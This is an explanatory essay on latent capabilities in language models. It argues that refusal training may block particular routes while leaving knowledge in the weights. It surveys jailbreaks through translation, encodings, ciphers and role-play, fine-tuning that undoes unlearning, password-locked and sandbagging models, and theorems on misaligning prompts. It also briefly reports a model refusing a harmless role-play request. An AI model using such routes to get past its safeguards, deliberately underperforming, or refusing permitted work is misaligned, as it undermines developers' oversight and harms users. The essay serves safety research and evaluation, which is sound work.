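# Latent capabilities in language models that survive the blocking of particular input routes

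## How language models gain abilities and are taught to refuse

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one piece at a time, what should come next. The models behind chat assistants can explain a tax form, fix a program or translate a letter. Some of what they have learned could also help a person do serious harm, so developers train them to decline dangerous requests, and they now usually refuse a plain request for help with a crime. Researchers disagree about what that training does to the model. One view is that it blocks particular ways of asking but leaves the model's ability to answer intact.

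Suppose a model's training text included many versions of the recipe for a certain lentil soup, and the developer wants to keep the recipe private. The developer trains the model to decline when someone asks for the recipe in English, but a user then asks for it in Portuguese.

### Pretraining

A model consists of a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations and a very large collection of numbers, its weights, which determine what those operations do to a piece of text. To process a request, the program splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and runs them through many layers of arithmetic. Each layer produces intermediate numbers called activations, which change with every input, while the weights stay the same. So the soup recipe, if the model has it, must be stored somewhere in the weights. The activations reflect what the model is computing about a particular request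 for it.

Pretraining sets a model's weights, which start out more or less random. The developer feeds text to the model, compares its prediction for each next token with the actual next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. This happens trillions of times, and nobody chooses which skills result. A model predicts the fourth line of a recipe better if it has learned something about recipes, and the same is true for chemistry or contract law. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) says that pretraining gives models capabilities "essentially indiscriminately". It cites GPT-2, a 2019 model that was trained on English documents but learned some basic French, apparently from short French phrases scattered through them.

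Most developers publish little about their training text. Of the 41 models in the audit *What Carries Forward?* (2026), 27 came with their weights but only limited access to their data and code. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is fully open, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists what went into it. Its pretraining text contains 5.9 trillion tokens from 3.87 billion documents. Roughly three quarters of the tokens come from web pages, 13.6 percent from academic PDFs and 6.9 percent from program code, with the rest from mathematics pages, papers and encyclopedias. The team began with 252.6 billion crawled web documents and discarded spam, adult sites, duplicates and pages without English text. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) gives a larger figure for that model, 17 trillion tokens. Developers can also leave out documents on a dangerous subject,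 a step known as data filtering; otherwise the model learns from any such documents that the crawl collected.

### Post-training and refusals

A freshly pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Given a request for the soup, it may produce more requests for soup, as if continuing a forum page. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, which relies on fine-tuning, or further training on a comparatively small dataset. Olmo 3's post-training has three steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference tuning then uses pairs of better and worse answers to shift the model toward the better ones. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes it more likely to produce answers like those that score well, for instance because a math result is correct.

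Refusals can enter at the first of these steps. As *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) sets out the procedure, the developer mixes ordinary requests, paired with helpful answers, with harmful requests, paired with refusals. Training on the mixture then minimizes a single quantity, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = − Σ log p(next token of the target answer, given the request and the answer so far)

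The loss falls as the model assigns higher probability to the target answer, whatever that answer is. After a harmful request the target is a refusal, so training makes refusal the probable continuation. In earlier experiments that the paper cites, refusals made up only about 5 percent of the training mixture, yet the trained models responded safely to about 95 percent of toxic prompts.

To train the model to refuse requests for the soup recipe, the developer would write a few thousand such requests in English and pair each with a polite apology. Training makes the apology likely after requests like these. The loss has no term for whether the recipe is still in the weights, so it could fall to almost zero whether or not it is.

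The figures Ettinger and colleagues give for Olmo 3 Instruct, the version meant for ordinary chat, show how small the safety share is in practice.

| Stage | Total material | Safety material |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 3.87 billion documents | no separate category |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2,152,112 prompts | 110,295 prompts (5.1%) |
| Preference tuning | 259,922 prompts | 26,671 prompts (10.3%) |
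| Reinforcement learning | 171,950 prompts | no separate category |

The fine-tuning row omits about 86,000 safety prompts that were used to fine-tune the reasoning model that the Instruct model was built from. Including them brings the supervised fine-tuning total to about 196,500 safety prompts. Pretraining still supplied nearly 20,000 documents for each of those prompts, and building the base model took more than 90 percent of the computing.

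The two bodies of data also differ in variety. Olmo's safety prompts come from three collections, while its pretraining data contains billions of documents on every subject people write about online. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) argues that because pretraining data is larger and more diverse than safety data, a model will have many abilities that its safety training doesn't cover. It calls the resulting failures mismatched generalization. These failures may occur in languages other than English, since existing safety datasets are mostly in English, as *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) points out. For example, a soup recipe may appear in pretraining data as a blog post, a shopping list or a Portuguese cookbook page, whereas the refusal examples are mostly questions in English.

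The second stage can also make a model more capable. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, find that improvements in capability increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training. Olmo 3's 32-billion-weight reasoning model rose from 66.2 to 78.1 percent on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, between the end of supervised fine-tuning and the final 3.1 version. Over the same steps, its score rose only from 85.3 to 86.4 on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and fell from 33.1 to 30.9 on PopQA, a test of factual recall. Rathi and Radford describe post-training as bringing out what pretraining put in. On this evidence, which comes from one model, their description fits factual knowledge, such as a soup recipe, better than it fits mathematical reasoning.

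### Closed and open-weight models

What an outsider can learn about a refusal depends on their access to the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own computers, and users reach the model through a chat window or an API, an interface for other software. Wei and colleagues consider a chat user who can reword a request any number of times and learn from the replies, but cannot see the weights or training data or change the developer's standing instructions. An API user may also receive the scores that the model assigns to possible next tokens, but never the activations. Some providers let customers fine-tune a closed model through the API, on the provider's terms. The developer can also screen inputs and outputs.

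Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately, record its activations and fine-tune it on any data. They can also easily switch off any filter the developer ships with it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that advanced open-weight models lag the best closed ones by only several months, and that a worst-case risk assessment of an open-weight model has to include malicious fine-tuning.

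The operator of a closed soup model therefore has to worry about clever questions. If the same model is open-weight, a cook can also look at its activations while it processes the English request, and can retrain it if it apologizes instead of answering. Outside researchers also depend on open weights for this kind of access, which is why so much of the evidence about how refusal works internally comes from open-weight models.

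### Jailbreaks and attack success rates

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse. Wei and colleagues define a jailbreak attempt as submitting a modified version of a forbidden prompt to get an on-topic response to the original. The Portuguese question about soup is a jailbreak if it gets the model to comply.

Researchers summarize such tests as an attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that a model answers with unsafe help. The rate depends on what counts as help and how many attempts the attacker gets. Neuwinger and colleagues use another language model to judge whether a response counts. Wei and colleagues count any on-topic answer as a success without scoring its accuracy, so their rates measure how often refusal fails rather than how useful the answers would be to a criminal. According to the second key update of the *International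 AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers get past safeguards about half the time when they have ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, that would mean a success rate of about 7 percent on each.

Neuwinger and colleagues ran an experiment similar to the soup one, but with real harmful requests. They took 200 requests from HarmBench, a public test set, and produced versions in 60 languages. Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct complied with none of the English originals and 13.7 percent of the translated versions. On a second set of 500 requests, from WildGuardMix, its compliance rate rose from 2.8 percent in English to 10.7 percent in translation. WildGuardMix is one of the three collections in Olmo's safety data, so the model may have trained on some of the requests that it later answered in other languages. The translated versions also varied the wording and some of the details, so language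 may not account for the whole gap.

By contrast, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-20B stayed below 1 percent in both English and translation, although GPT-OSS-20B also refused 31.8 percent of harmless requests built on the same templates. Llama-3.3-70B was weaker in English (13.0 percent) than in translation (5.3 percent). Asking in Portuguese therefore weakens refusal in some models but not in all. Refusal in both languages also doesn't show whether the recipe is still in the weights.

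### Testing for dangerous knowledge

Researchers who study whether a model has dangerous knowledge need a test that does not itself reveal dangerous information. Many use WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of four-option multiple-choice questions that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) built with specialists for more than $200,000 and described in *The WMDP Benchmark*. That paper reports 4,157 questions, but the released set has 3,668, according to *Exploration Hacking* (2026). *ICCU* (2026) lists 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

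The questions cover material that is close to hazardous knowledge or a component of it, and experts removed any they judged sensitive. The test is therefore a proxy for hazardous knowledge. To check how good a proxy it is, Li and colleagues tested two models on 122 biology questions they had held back as too sensitive to publish. The models scored about as well on these as on the public questions.

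To score a model, researchers compare the values it assigns to the letters A, B, C and D and take the highest as its answer. Guessing yields 25 percent. Yi-34B-Chat, an open-weight chat model, scored 76.3 percent on biology and 45.8 percent on cybersecurity. The method always extracts a letter, so a model that would apologize and decline to answer in conversation does not lose points for it.

WMDP measures factual knowledge and does not test whether a model can carry out a project. Li and colleagues caution that a model with a high score may lack the reasoning to combine what it knows into the steps that a weapon would require. They take a low score as a sign that the model probably lacks the knowledge.

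A model that stops answering a question may not have lost the ability to answer it, because a model can hold more knowledge than its outputs reveal. Suppose two models trained to refuse requests for a soup recipe both refuse in English and Portuguese, and do equally badly on a quiz about the ingredients. The recipe could be gone from one model's weights but still present in the other's, where an unusual phrasing or a few hours of fine-tuning would bring it back.

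## What counts as a latent capability

A latent capability is an ability that a model does not show in ordinary use but that someone can recover with far less effort than teaching it from scratch would take. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a model with a latent capability and a model without it can score the same before any further training. The difference appears when someone trains both models to show the ability and measures how many examples, how many training steps or how much computing each one needs.

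Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, use a narrower definition. A model exhibits a capability if it responds well across a representative set of inputs, and possesses it if it would do so under some "reasonable" prompt that does not itself supply the ability. Asking a model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting in a French–English dictionary is not. Their definition leaves out abilities that appear only after a little fine-tuning, although, as they note, anyone with the weights could exploit those too. A definition based on the effort needed to recover an ability covers both those that prompting reveals and those that require fine-tuning, but researchers have not agreed on how much less effort counts as "far less".

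Showing that a model lacks a capability is harder than showing that it has one, because an untested prompt might still elicit it. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that there are vastly more possible 20-token prompts than particles in the known universe. Tests that only vary the input can't cover them all, so they give a lower bound on the worst a model could do.

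### Propensity, knowledge and access

Propensity is what a model tends to do. Refusal training lowers a model's propensity to give out the soup recipe, whether or not the recipe is in the weights. Propensity can also vary with the user. Greenblatt and colleagues cite an earlier finding that some models gave worse answers to people who introduced themselves as uneducated.

Knowledge means stored facts, such as a recipe's ingredients and their quantities. Many capabilities, such as assisting a cook, require more than knowledge. A model could recite the ingredients perfectly but be unable to scale the recipe up for forty guests or replace a missing spice.

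Access covers whatever the model can look up or the user gives it. A model with a search tool could find the recipe online even if its weights did not encode it. Greenblatt and colleagues caution that fine-tuning a model does not help estimate how much tools would add, so an evaluator has to test tools separately.

Anyone who claims that a model has a capability also has to state which inputs the claim covers. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an 8-bit adder, a circuit that can add only numbers of up to eight bits. Similarly, a model may recognize the sentiment of a passage in one language but not in another, so a failure in Portuguese doesn't show that the model would fail in English.

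### The relearning test and its control

In a relearning test, researchers take a model that seems to lack a capability, fine-tune it on a small amount of relevant material and see how quickly the capability returns. A fast return suggests the model had the capability all along. But a model can also learn a capability from scratch during fine-tuning, for example when the training examples contain the information it lacked. The test therefore needs a control, which is a comparable model that never learned the material and gets the same fine-tuning.

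In a hypothetical example, two models score at chance on a test of some skill, and researchers set a target of 80 percent. The first model never had the skill and needs 10,000 training steps to reach the target, while the second has the skill but doesn't show it on the test and needs only 20. The second model recovers the skill in one five-hundredth of the training steps needed to learn it, so the skill was latent. If the first model had needed only 25 steps, the second model's 20 would not be evidence of a hidden skill, because the skill would be easy to learn.

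A proper control is expensive because it requires pretraining a second model on the same text minus the relevant material. Some researchers use other ways to rule out that fine-tuning taught the model the knowledge. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) fine-tuned models on some of the facts that unlearning should have removed, then tested them on other facts that nobody could guess from the first set. This recovered 88 percent of the original accuracy. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) trained on unrelated data and still recovered almost all of the lost performance, which is hard to explain as teaching. Both methods can show that knowledge survived, but if a method recovers nothing, the knowledge may be gone or the method may have been too weak to reach it.

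Researchers can measure how much fine-tuning a model needs to reach a chosen level of performance, or how well it performs after a fixed amount of fine-tuning. Rathi and Radford use the first method, measuring the fine-tuning compute a model needs to match one trained on unfiltered data. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) use the second in the larger experiments of *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They fine-tune every model on the same 512 text sequences, about half a million tokens, and keep the version that predicts held-out text best. This fixed amount represents an attacker with limited means. They expect that with much more data or compute, even a model that never saw the relevant material would partly acquire the capability.

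### The wrapper finding

Jain and colleagues studied what fine-tuning does to an existing skill, using small models whose abilities they controlled. In one experiment, they pretrained a model to count certain letters in a string, then fine-tuned it to count only the letter b. They arranged some of the fine-tuning data so that b always occurred exactly once more than a. A model that could already count a's could therefore get the right answer by counting them and adding one.

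Models that had rarely practised counting b's in pretraining seemed to lose the ability to count a's after fine-tuning, but a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, could still recover the number of a's. When fine-tuning used a low learning rate, which keeps each change to the weights small, deleting 5 to 15 neurons improved the model's count of a's. Jain and colleagues call a small, localized change of the kind fine-tuning made here a wrapper, because it alters the output of an ability that remains in the model.

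They then trained the models to count a's again. Models that had practised both letters in pretraining recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps, while models that had rarely seen b took about 3,000. A control that had learned to count b but never a needed 4,500 steps, and reached perfect accuracy only at the higher of two learning rates. The wrapper was clearest in the models that had rarely seen b, and they recovered the hidden skill only about one and a half times as fast as the control learned it.

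The team also tried a slightly more realistic task with models trained on short children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. The table compares one of the six fine-tuned models with a control whose pretraining stories contained no twists.

| Steps of training to write twists | Model that had learned to stop | Control that never saw twists |
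|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% of stories | 12% of stories |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

The speed of improvement shows that the first model could already write twists. It wrote more of them after 30 steps than the control did after 300. The first and last scores don't show this, because the two models started level and the control finished slightly ahead. The control's initial 12 percent presumably includes accidental twists and stories that the GPT-3.5 classifier mislabelled.

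These results come from small models and from fine-tuning at learning rates well below those of pretraining. A higher rate changed the underlying computation in some experiments, and Jain and colleagues say only that fine-tuning "rarely" alters capabilities. Their evidence doesn't cover the heavy post-training that improves a model's mathematical reasoning.

### Password-locked models

Nobody knows how much ability is hidden in an ordinary model, so nobody can tell whether a recovery attempt found all of it. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by deliberately hiding a known ability. They trained models to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. One of their coding models, with 7 billion weights, wrote code like a model with 1 billion weights unless the prompt contained the password. The researchers then tried to unlock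 the models by fine-tuning them without the password, and used the models' scores with the password as the upper limit on what could be recovered.

A single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing code. On these tasks, 512 demonstrations worked little better than four. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries less information. Training on one subject often unlocked others, even when each had its own password.

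Demonstrations from a mediocre model did not restore the locked models' full ability, however many the researchers used. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers without showing any, usually recovered most of the ability, but only if the locked model sometimes got an answer right by itself. The locked model rarely did so in mathematics, where the weak model it imitated was very poor. A failed recovery can therefore reflect poor training material rather than a missing ability.

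Greenblatt and colleagues also tested whether abilities hidden through fine-tuning are unusually easy to recover. They trained very small models on a toy task, locking some from the start of training and others afterwards. The models locked from the start took two to four times as much data to unlock, although the total was still small. This qualifies the wrapper finding, since an ability can be latent without sitting under a thin layer added at the end, and may then take more data to recover.

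Later studies found the same pattern in larger models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) restored full performance in password-locked models based on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 by training them on one correct demonstration. The same training sometimes improved models with no hidden capability, which is another reason to use a control. They also caution that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform without being trained to. Researchers still use password-locked models. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) includes a version whose activations and answers both change when the password is missing. Che and colleagues found that 16 steps of fine-tuning could undo most of the unlearning methods they tried on an 8-billion-parameter model.

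### Measures in compute and information

Two published measures express a model's ability as an amount of training. Both start from its loss on text from a given subject. Roland and colleagues compare it with a baseline model trained on all the data:

compute ratio = (baseline training steps needed to reach the model's loss) ÷ (baseline training steps needed to reach the baseline's final loss)

A ratio of 1.0 means the model predicts the subject as well as the finished baseline does. At 0.5, it does as well as the baseline did halfway through training.

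Rathi and Radford use an effective compute slowdown, which compares a model trained on filtered data with models trained on everything:

compute slowdown = (compute used to train the filtered model) ÷ (compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss)

If a filtered model took 1,000 units of compute to train and an unfiltered one could match its loss with 10, the slowdown would be 100-fold. A high slowdown and a low compute ratio both mean that the model does poorly on the subject. Neither alone shows whether the ability is hidden or absent, because a model whose knowledge is hidden would also predict badly. Roland and colleagues therefore calculate the compute ratio again after fine-tuning.

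Donoway and colleagues instead measure how much a model learns during fine-tuning, in bits. Their excess description length adds up, over the training examples, how much worse the model predicted each answer before training on it than the finished model predicts new answers:

EDL = Σ (loss on each example before training on it − final loss on new examples)

A model that starts 2 bits worse than its final level and reaches that level after one example has an EDL of 2 bits. If it instead improves steadily over 1,000 examples, averaging 1 bit worse than its final level along the way, its EDL is 1,000 bits. Random answers add nothing to EDL on average, because a model can't learn anything general from them. *Bits That Count* applies the measure to several model families and to tasks from arithmetic to reading comprehension. It reports that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude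 less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. Another measure is the number of weights that have to change. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights recovered up to half of the gain from full fine-tuning.

### Hard cases

If a model recovers a skill after ten examples, that is strong evidence of a latent capability, provided the examples do not contain the test answers and a control gains little from them. Donoway and colleagues explain that so few examples can be enough because a model may already have several ways of responding, and one example may show it which to use. For instance, a correct reply to "What is 2 + 2?" could be "4" or "a simple addition problem". However, the ten examples might have taught the model only a format. A model that already gave correct answers in a form the grader rejected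 would improve sharply even though the capability was never hidden, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself.

A model that can answer a question only when given a document is showing that it has access to the answer and can read. If the document contains a soup recipe, a correct answer isn't evidence that the recipe is stored in the model's weights. A researcher could test for that by replacing the document with a page about growing lentils. If the model still gives the exact recipe, it must have already learned it.

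Long reasoning is harder to fit into the definition. A model that was never trained on the recipe might work out a decent soup from what it learned about lentils and stock. This counts as a capability because some input leads the model to the answer, and it is latent if the operator normally cuts the reasoning short. But it requires extra computation for each question instead of one round of training. A control model could probably work out the same soup, so a relearning test would show no gap between the two. That result would be correct, since neither model has a hidden recipe, but both might still produce the soup that a developer wanted to prevent.

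The last case is a model that complies but answers wrongly. Wei and colleagues would count such an answer as a successful jailbreak if it is on topic, although it shows only a propensity to comply. The model may lack the knowledge to do better, like some of the models that Rathi and Radford trained without medical text, which gave fluent but false medical answers. A password-locked model also complies and answers wrongly, although it could do better. Fine-tuning both kinds of model on a few correct answers would help tell them apart, because the locked model's score should rise on questions that the examples did not cover, while the other model would still need to learn most of the medicine.

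## The argument that refusal training closes routes and leaves the capability

Several authors have given parts of an argument about what refusal training can guarantee. Put together, it has three premises and two conclusions:

1. Pretraining makes a capability reachable through many forms of input.
2. Refusal training changes how the model behaves on the forms it covers, and leaves the capability largely intact.
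3. Nobody can list or cover all the forms that reach the capability.
4. So success against the known routes does not show that no route remains.
5. So only removing the capability gives an assurance that does not depend on knowing the routes.

Statement 4 is a weak conclusion about what tests can show. Statement 5 is much stronger because it rules out every alternative to removal, so a person can accept the first four statements and still reject it.

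### Many forms of input

If the first premise is true, a model that has learned the soup recipe should be able to supply it in response to any form of request it can read, whatever form the recipe had in the training text. New routes should also open as models improve. Wei and colleagues found an example in 2023, when GPT-3.5 Turbo could not understand requests in a common text encoding but the more capable GPT-4 could follow them. The premise would be false if models could use knowledge only in the form in which they learned it, so that a model could supply a recipe learned from English pages only when asked in English.

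A more serious objection is that a model may misread a request in an unusual form and give a useless answer. When the same researchers put harmful requests to GPT-4 in a simple letter-substitution cipher, 62 percent of the replies were too unclear to count as either refusals or answers. Such a route is of little use to a criminal, at least until a better model is available.

### A change in behaviour

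Fine-tuning acts on a model's outputs. *Deep Forgetting and Unlearning for Safely Scoped LLMs*, a research agenda on removing unwanted capabilities, argues that it therefore does little to make a model forget what it knows. If so, a small change to a refusal-trained model should restore its old answers at close to their original quality. Any unsafe answers the model still gives after refusal training should also resemble the ones it gave before.

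In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained six open-weight models, the largest with 14 billion weights, to reason about safety rules before answering. Each model's activations resembled those of its original version more on unsafe answers than on safe ones. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cautions that the causal evidence for a separable refusal mechanism covers only the model families that researchers have tested. A relearning test could refute the premise by showing that the refusal-trained model learned the dangerous material no faster than the control.

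One can also accept that refusal training leaves the capability in place but deny that this matters. A locksmith's neighbours rely on her honesty, even though she is able to open their doors. *Safety Cases* (2024) sorts arguments that an AI system is safe into four categories (inability, control, trustworthiness and deference), and only inability arguments require the capability to be absent. On this view, a lasting change in the model's disposition may be enough for safety.

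But nobody can put the same request to the locksmith ten thousand times in different words, with no memory on her part of the earlier attempts. A model's disposition has to hold against the most effective input that anyone can find. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove a theorem about such inputs. They write the probability distribution P of a model's text as a mixture of an ill-behaved part P₋ and a well-behaved part P₊:

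P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

Safety training makes α, the weight of the ill-behaved part, very small. A prompt, however, works like evidence about which part the text comes from. Each sentence typical of P₋ shifts the balance towards it, on average by more than some amount β. It follows that a bad enough prompt exists with a length, in sentences, of

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

"Bad enough" means that the model's behaviour, scored from −1 to +1, falls to within ε of an upper bound on the ill-behaved part's score. Because α enters only through its logarithm, making the ill-behaved part a thousand times rarer adds just 6.9/β sentences. Wolf and colleagues put β between 5 and 20 for the Llama models they measured, so an attacker would need between about 0.3 and 1.4 extra sentences to offset the thousandfold improvement.

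The theorem assumes that P₋ stays ill-behaved under every prompt, and the experiments tested traits and opinions, such as agreeableness, not dangerous knowledge. The theorem also covers only behaviour, so it would not apply if training brought α to zero, even if the soup recipe stayed in the weights. Changing the model's disposition could therefore be enough in principle, but under these assumptions even a strong disposition to refuse is not enough while α is above zero.

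### Forms that nobody has listed

Users can combine languages, encodings, output formats and fictional settings, which multiplies the number of possible routes. Wei and colleagues found that the strongest attacks they tested were combinations of simple ones, and they expect the number of combinations to grow as models gain abilities.

Two theoretical results show how hard it is to check every form an output can take from outside the model. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) consider a checker that judges a model's outputs by their meaning, and assume that the model can rewrite its output with any reversible transformation the user specifies. Any permitted text, such as a shopping list, could then be a forbidden text in a private code, so a checker that doesn't know the code has to allow everything or forbid everything.

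Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a similar result for inputs. They construct models for which no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof relies on a standard kind of cryptographic puzzle that takes a set amount of computation to solve, more than the filter can perform but within the model's capacity. They concede that these models are contrived.

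Neither proof applies directly to refusal training, because a model that can decode a request can also judge what it has decoded. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety can't come from filters alone and that intelligence and judgment belong together. The best objection to the third premise therefore remains open. A developer may not need a list, because training on some forms might teach a model to refuse harmful content in forms it never saw.

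*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes a jailbreak as a failure of invariance, since the wording changes the response while the harmful intent stays the same. It trains a model to give a disguised request the same refusal as the plain one. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) presents a defence that learns to strengthen or weaken selected attention heads, which are components of a model's layers. One version, trained on plain harmful requests but no jailbreaks, rejected 96.44 percent of attacks on average, compared with 96.58 percent for a version also trained on two families of jailbreak.

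The third premise predicts that training on some forms leaves others open, and that prediction did badly here. Still, about one attack in 28 got through, and the defence wrongly refused 10.32 percent of the requests in a test of over-refusal. The researchers also tested known families of attack. A harder test would use attacks invented after training ended, including forms that only later models can read. If refusal worked as well on those attacks as it does on plain requests, the number of possible forms would no longer matter.

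### The weak conclusion

The weak conclusion holds even if refusal generalizes well, because a model can score well against known attacks and still be vulnerable to an unknown one. If it is right, some models will pass every test available at release and fail a later one. Success against one family of attacks can also be misleading. Claude v1.3, an Anthropic model from 2023, resisted every role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried, including some that worked on GPT-4. It even refused a harmless request in the same role-play form, which suggests that it had learned to recognize the form as much as the harm. Yet for each of their 32 harmful requests, at least one of 28 attacks succeeded.

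No search can try every possible input, so refuting the weak conclusion for a given model would take an argument that covers them all. A critic can reply that all testing has this limit, and that engineers open bridges without trying every load. That is partly fair, since we can't infer from the weak conclusion alone how likely an open route is. But attackers, unlike traffic on a bridge, search for the cases that testing missed, and they share what they find.

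### A precedent in computer security

Computer security has an earlier example of a block that worked as designed but protected less than people thought. A running program's memory holds both instructions and data. Attackers used to exploit bugs to write their own instructions into memory and make the program run them. Defenders then marked each region of memory as writable or executable, but never both, so that nothing an attacker wrote could run. Intel and AMD built support for this into their processors, and the major operating systems adopted it.

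*The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone* (Shacham, 2007) showed that an attacker who had gained control of a program could carry out any computation without injecting any code, by chaining together short fragments of code already there. Deleting the most useful functions from the program's standard library did not prevent this, as some defenders had hoped it would, because the fragments were only two or three instructions long and did not depend on those functions. *Return-Oriented Programming* (Roemer, Buchanan and colleagues) describes the underlying mistake as a "flawed, but pervasive, assumption" that keeping out malicious code keeps out malicious computation.

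Refusal training resembles non-executable memory in one important respect, in that both block an entry route without changing what the system can compute once something gets past the block. Non-executable memory left all the program's existing code in place, much as training a model to refuse English questions about soup leaves the recipe in the weights.

The analogy with non-executable memory breaks down because a memory rule is fixed, while a model learns its refusals from examples and may extend them to forms of request that the examples did not include. Learning also makes the block less reliable. Non-executable memory stops injected code every time, but a refusal-trained model sometimes complies with a plain request of the kind it was trained to refuse.

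The history also suggests that removal is not the only solution. Roemer and colleagues recommend control-flow integrity, a defence that restricts a program to the paths its design allows. Deleting the dangerous parts had failed, but this defence can provably stop an attacker from taking control while leaving every reusable fragment in place. A comparable guarantee for a language model would have to cover every input, which testing cannot do.

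### The strong conclusion

*Deep Forgetting and Unlearning for Safely Scoped LLMs* argues that removing capabilities a model does not need for its intended use gives some protection even against problems that its developers could not elicit or imagine before release. Rathi and Radford add that safeguards applied after pretraining keep developers and attackers in a perpetual "cat-and-mouse game". The strong conclusion is that removal will hold up against later attacks and that nothing short of removal can offer the same assurance, so a counterexample to either claim would refute it.

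Glukhov and colleagues give a counterexample to the second half of the argument, in which a provider restricts a model to outputs approved in advance. Suppose a soup company lets its model choose only among 500 replies that the staff have read, none of which contains the recipe. The recipe is still in the weights, and nobody knows which inputs would otherwise make the model reveal it, so the weak conclusion holds in full. Yet the company can be sure that the model won't give a customer the recipe, without knowing a single route to it. The strong conclusion is therefore false as a general claim. The restriction removes most of what makes a language model useful, however, and it works only while the company keeps the weights private.

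Developers who want a general assistant can settle for a different kind of assurance, based on how difficult misuse is for an attacker. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical assistant that has a dangerous capability, so its developer cannot argue that it is unable to cause harm. The developer pays a red team to try to evade the safeguards and records how many harmful requests each member gets answered in a given time. A second model uses these results to estimate the risk, based on how long a novice with less than $30,000 would keep trying. After release, the red team keeps looking for jailbreaks, and the developer retrains the assistant and its filters on newly found ones every 24 hours. If the estimated risk approaches a set limit, the developer has a month to reduce it.

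This plan assumes that undiscovered routes exist, and it needs them to be hard to find and quick to close. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, likewise aims to make misuse "difficult or unappealing", and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expects inability arguments to lose their central place as systems cross dangerous capability thresholds. Wolf and colleagues' theorem gives the approach limited support, since a better-aligned model takes a longer prompt to misalign, but they also suspect that common safety training raises β, which shortens the prompt again. Difficulty is a poor defence against a well-funded attacker or where one success would be catastrophic. Clymer and colleagues confine their argument to assistants that users reach through an API, because developers cannot ban an account or patch a model when the model runs on someone else's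 computer.

The first half of the strong conclusion also has problems. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) warns that a model may rebuild a deleted capability by recombining the harmless knowledge it keeps. Glukhov and colleagues point out that a user can also do some of the combining, by collecting harmless pieces in separate conversations. Filtering the training data avoids the need for deletion, but the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* notes that developers struggle to ensure they have found all the harmful material in such large datasets.

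Checking that a capability has been removed brings back the problem that removal was meant to solve, because the tests cover only known routes. *Deep Forgetting and Unlearning for Safely Scoped LLMs* lists what a successful method should withstand, including questions in rarely used languages, jailbreaks, light fine-tuning, relevant documents in the prompt and probes of the model's activations. Fine-tuning covers far more possible routes than any set of prompts, but a developer who infers from such tests that the capability is gone is still making an inference that the weak conclusion rules out. A developer who filtered the training data has independent evidence, because they know what text the model was trained on. Even then, the measured effect is to make the capability harder to learn. For the largest models that Rathi and Radford trained, filtering out medical text made training 7,000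 times less efficient at producing medical ability.

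## Encoded, enciphered and translated requests

Some models refuse a plain request but answer the same request when it is encoded, enciphered or translated. If the answer is correct, the model had the capability while it was refusing, and its safety training did not cover the other form. Wei and colleagues tested for this systematically in 2023 and proposed that jailbreaks exploit two failures of safety training, which they called mismatched generalization and competing objectives.

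Encoded requests are probably a case of mismatched generalization, the gap in safety coverage described earlier. A large model probably learns to read common text encodings during pretraining, but people who write refusal examples are unlikely to encode them, so the model may not learn to refuse an encoded request for the soup recipe.

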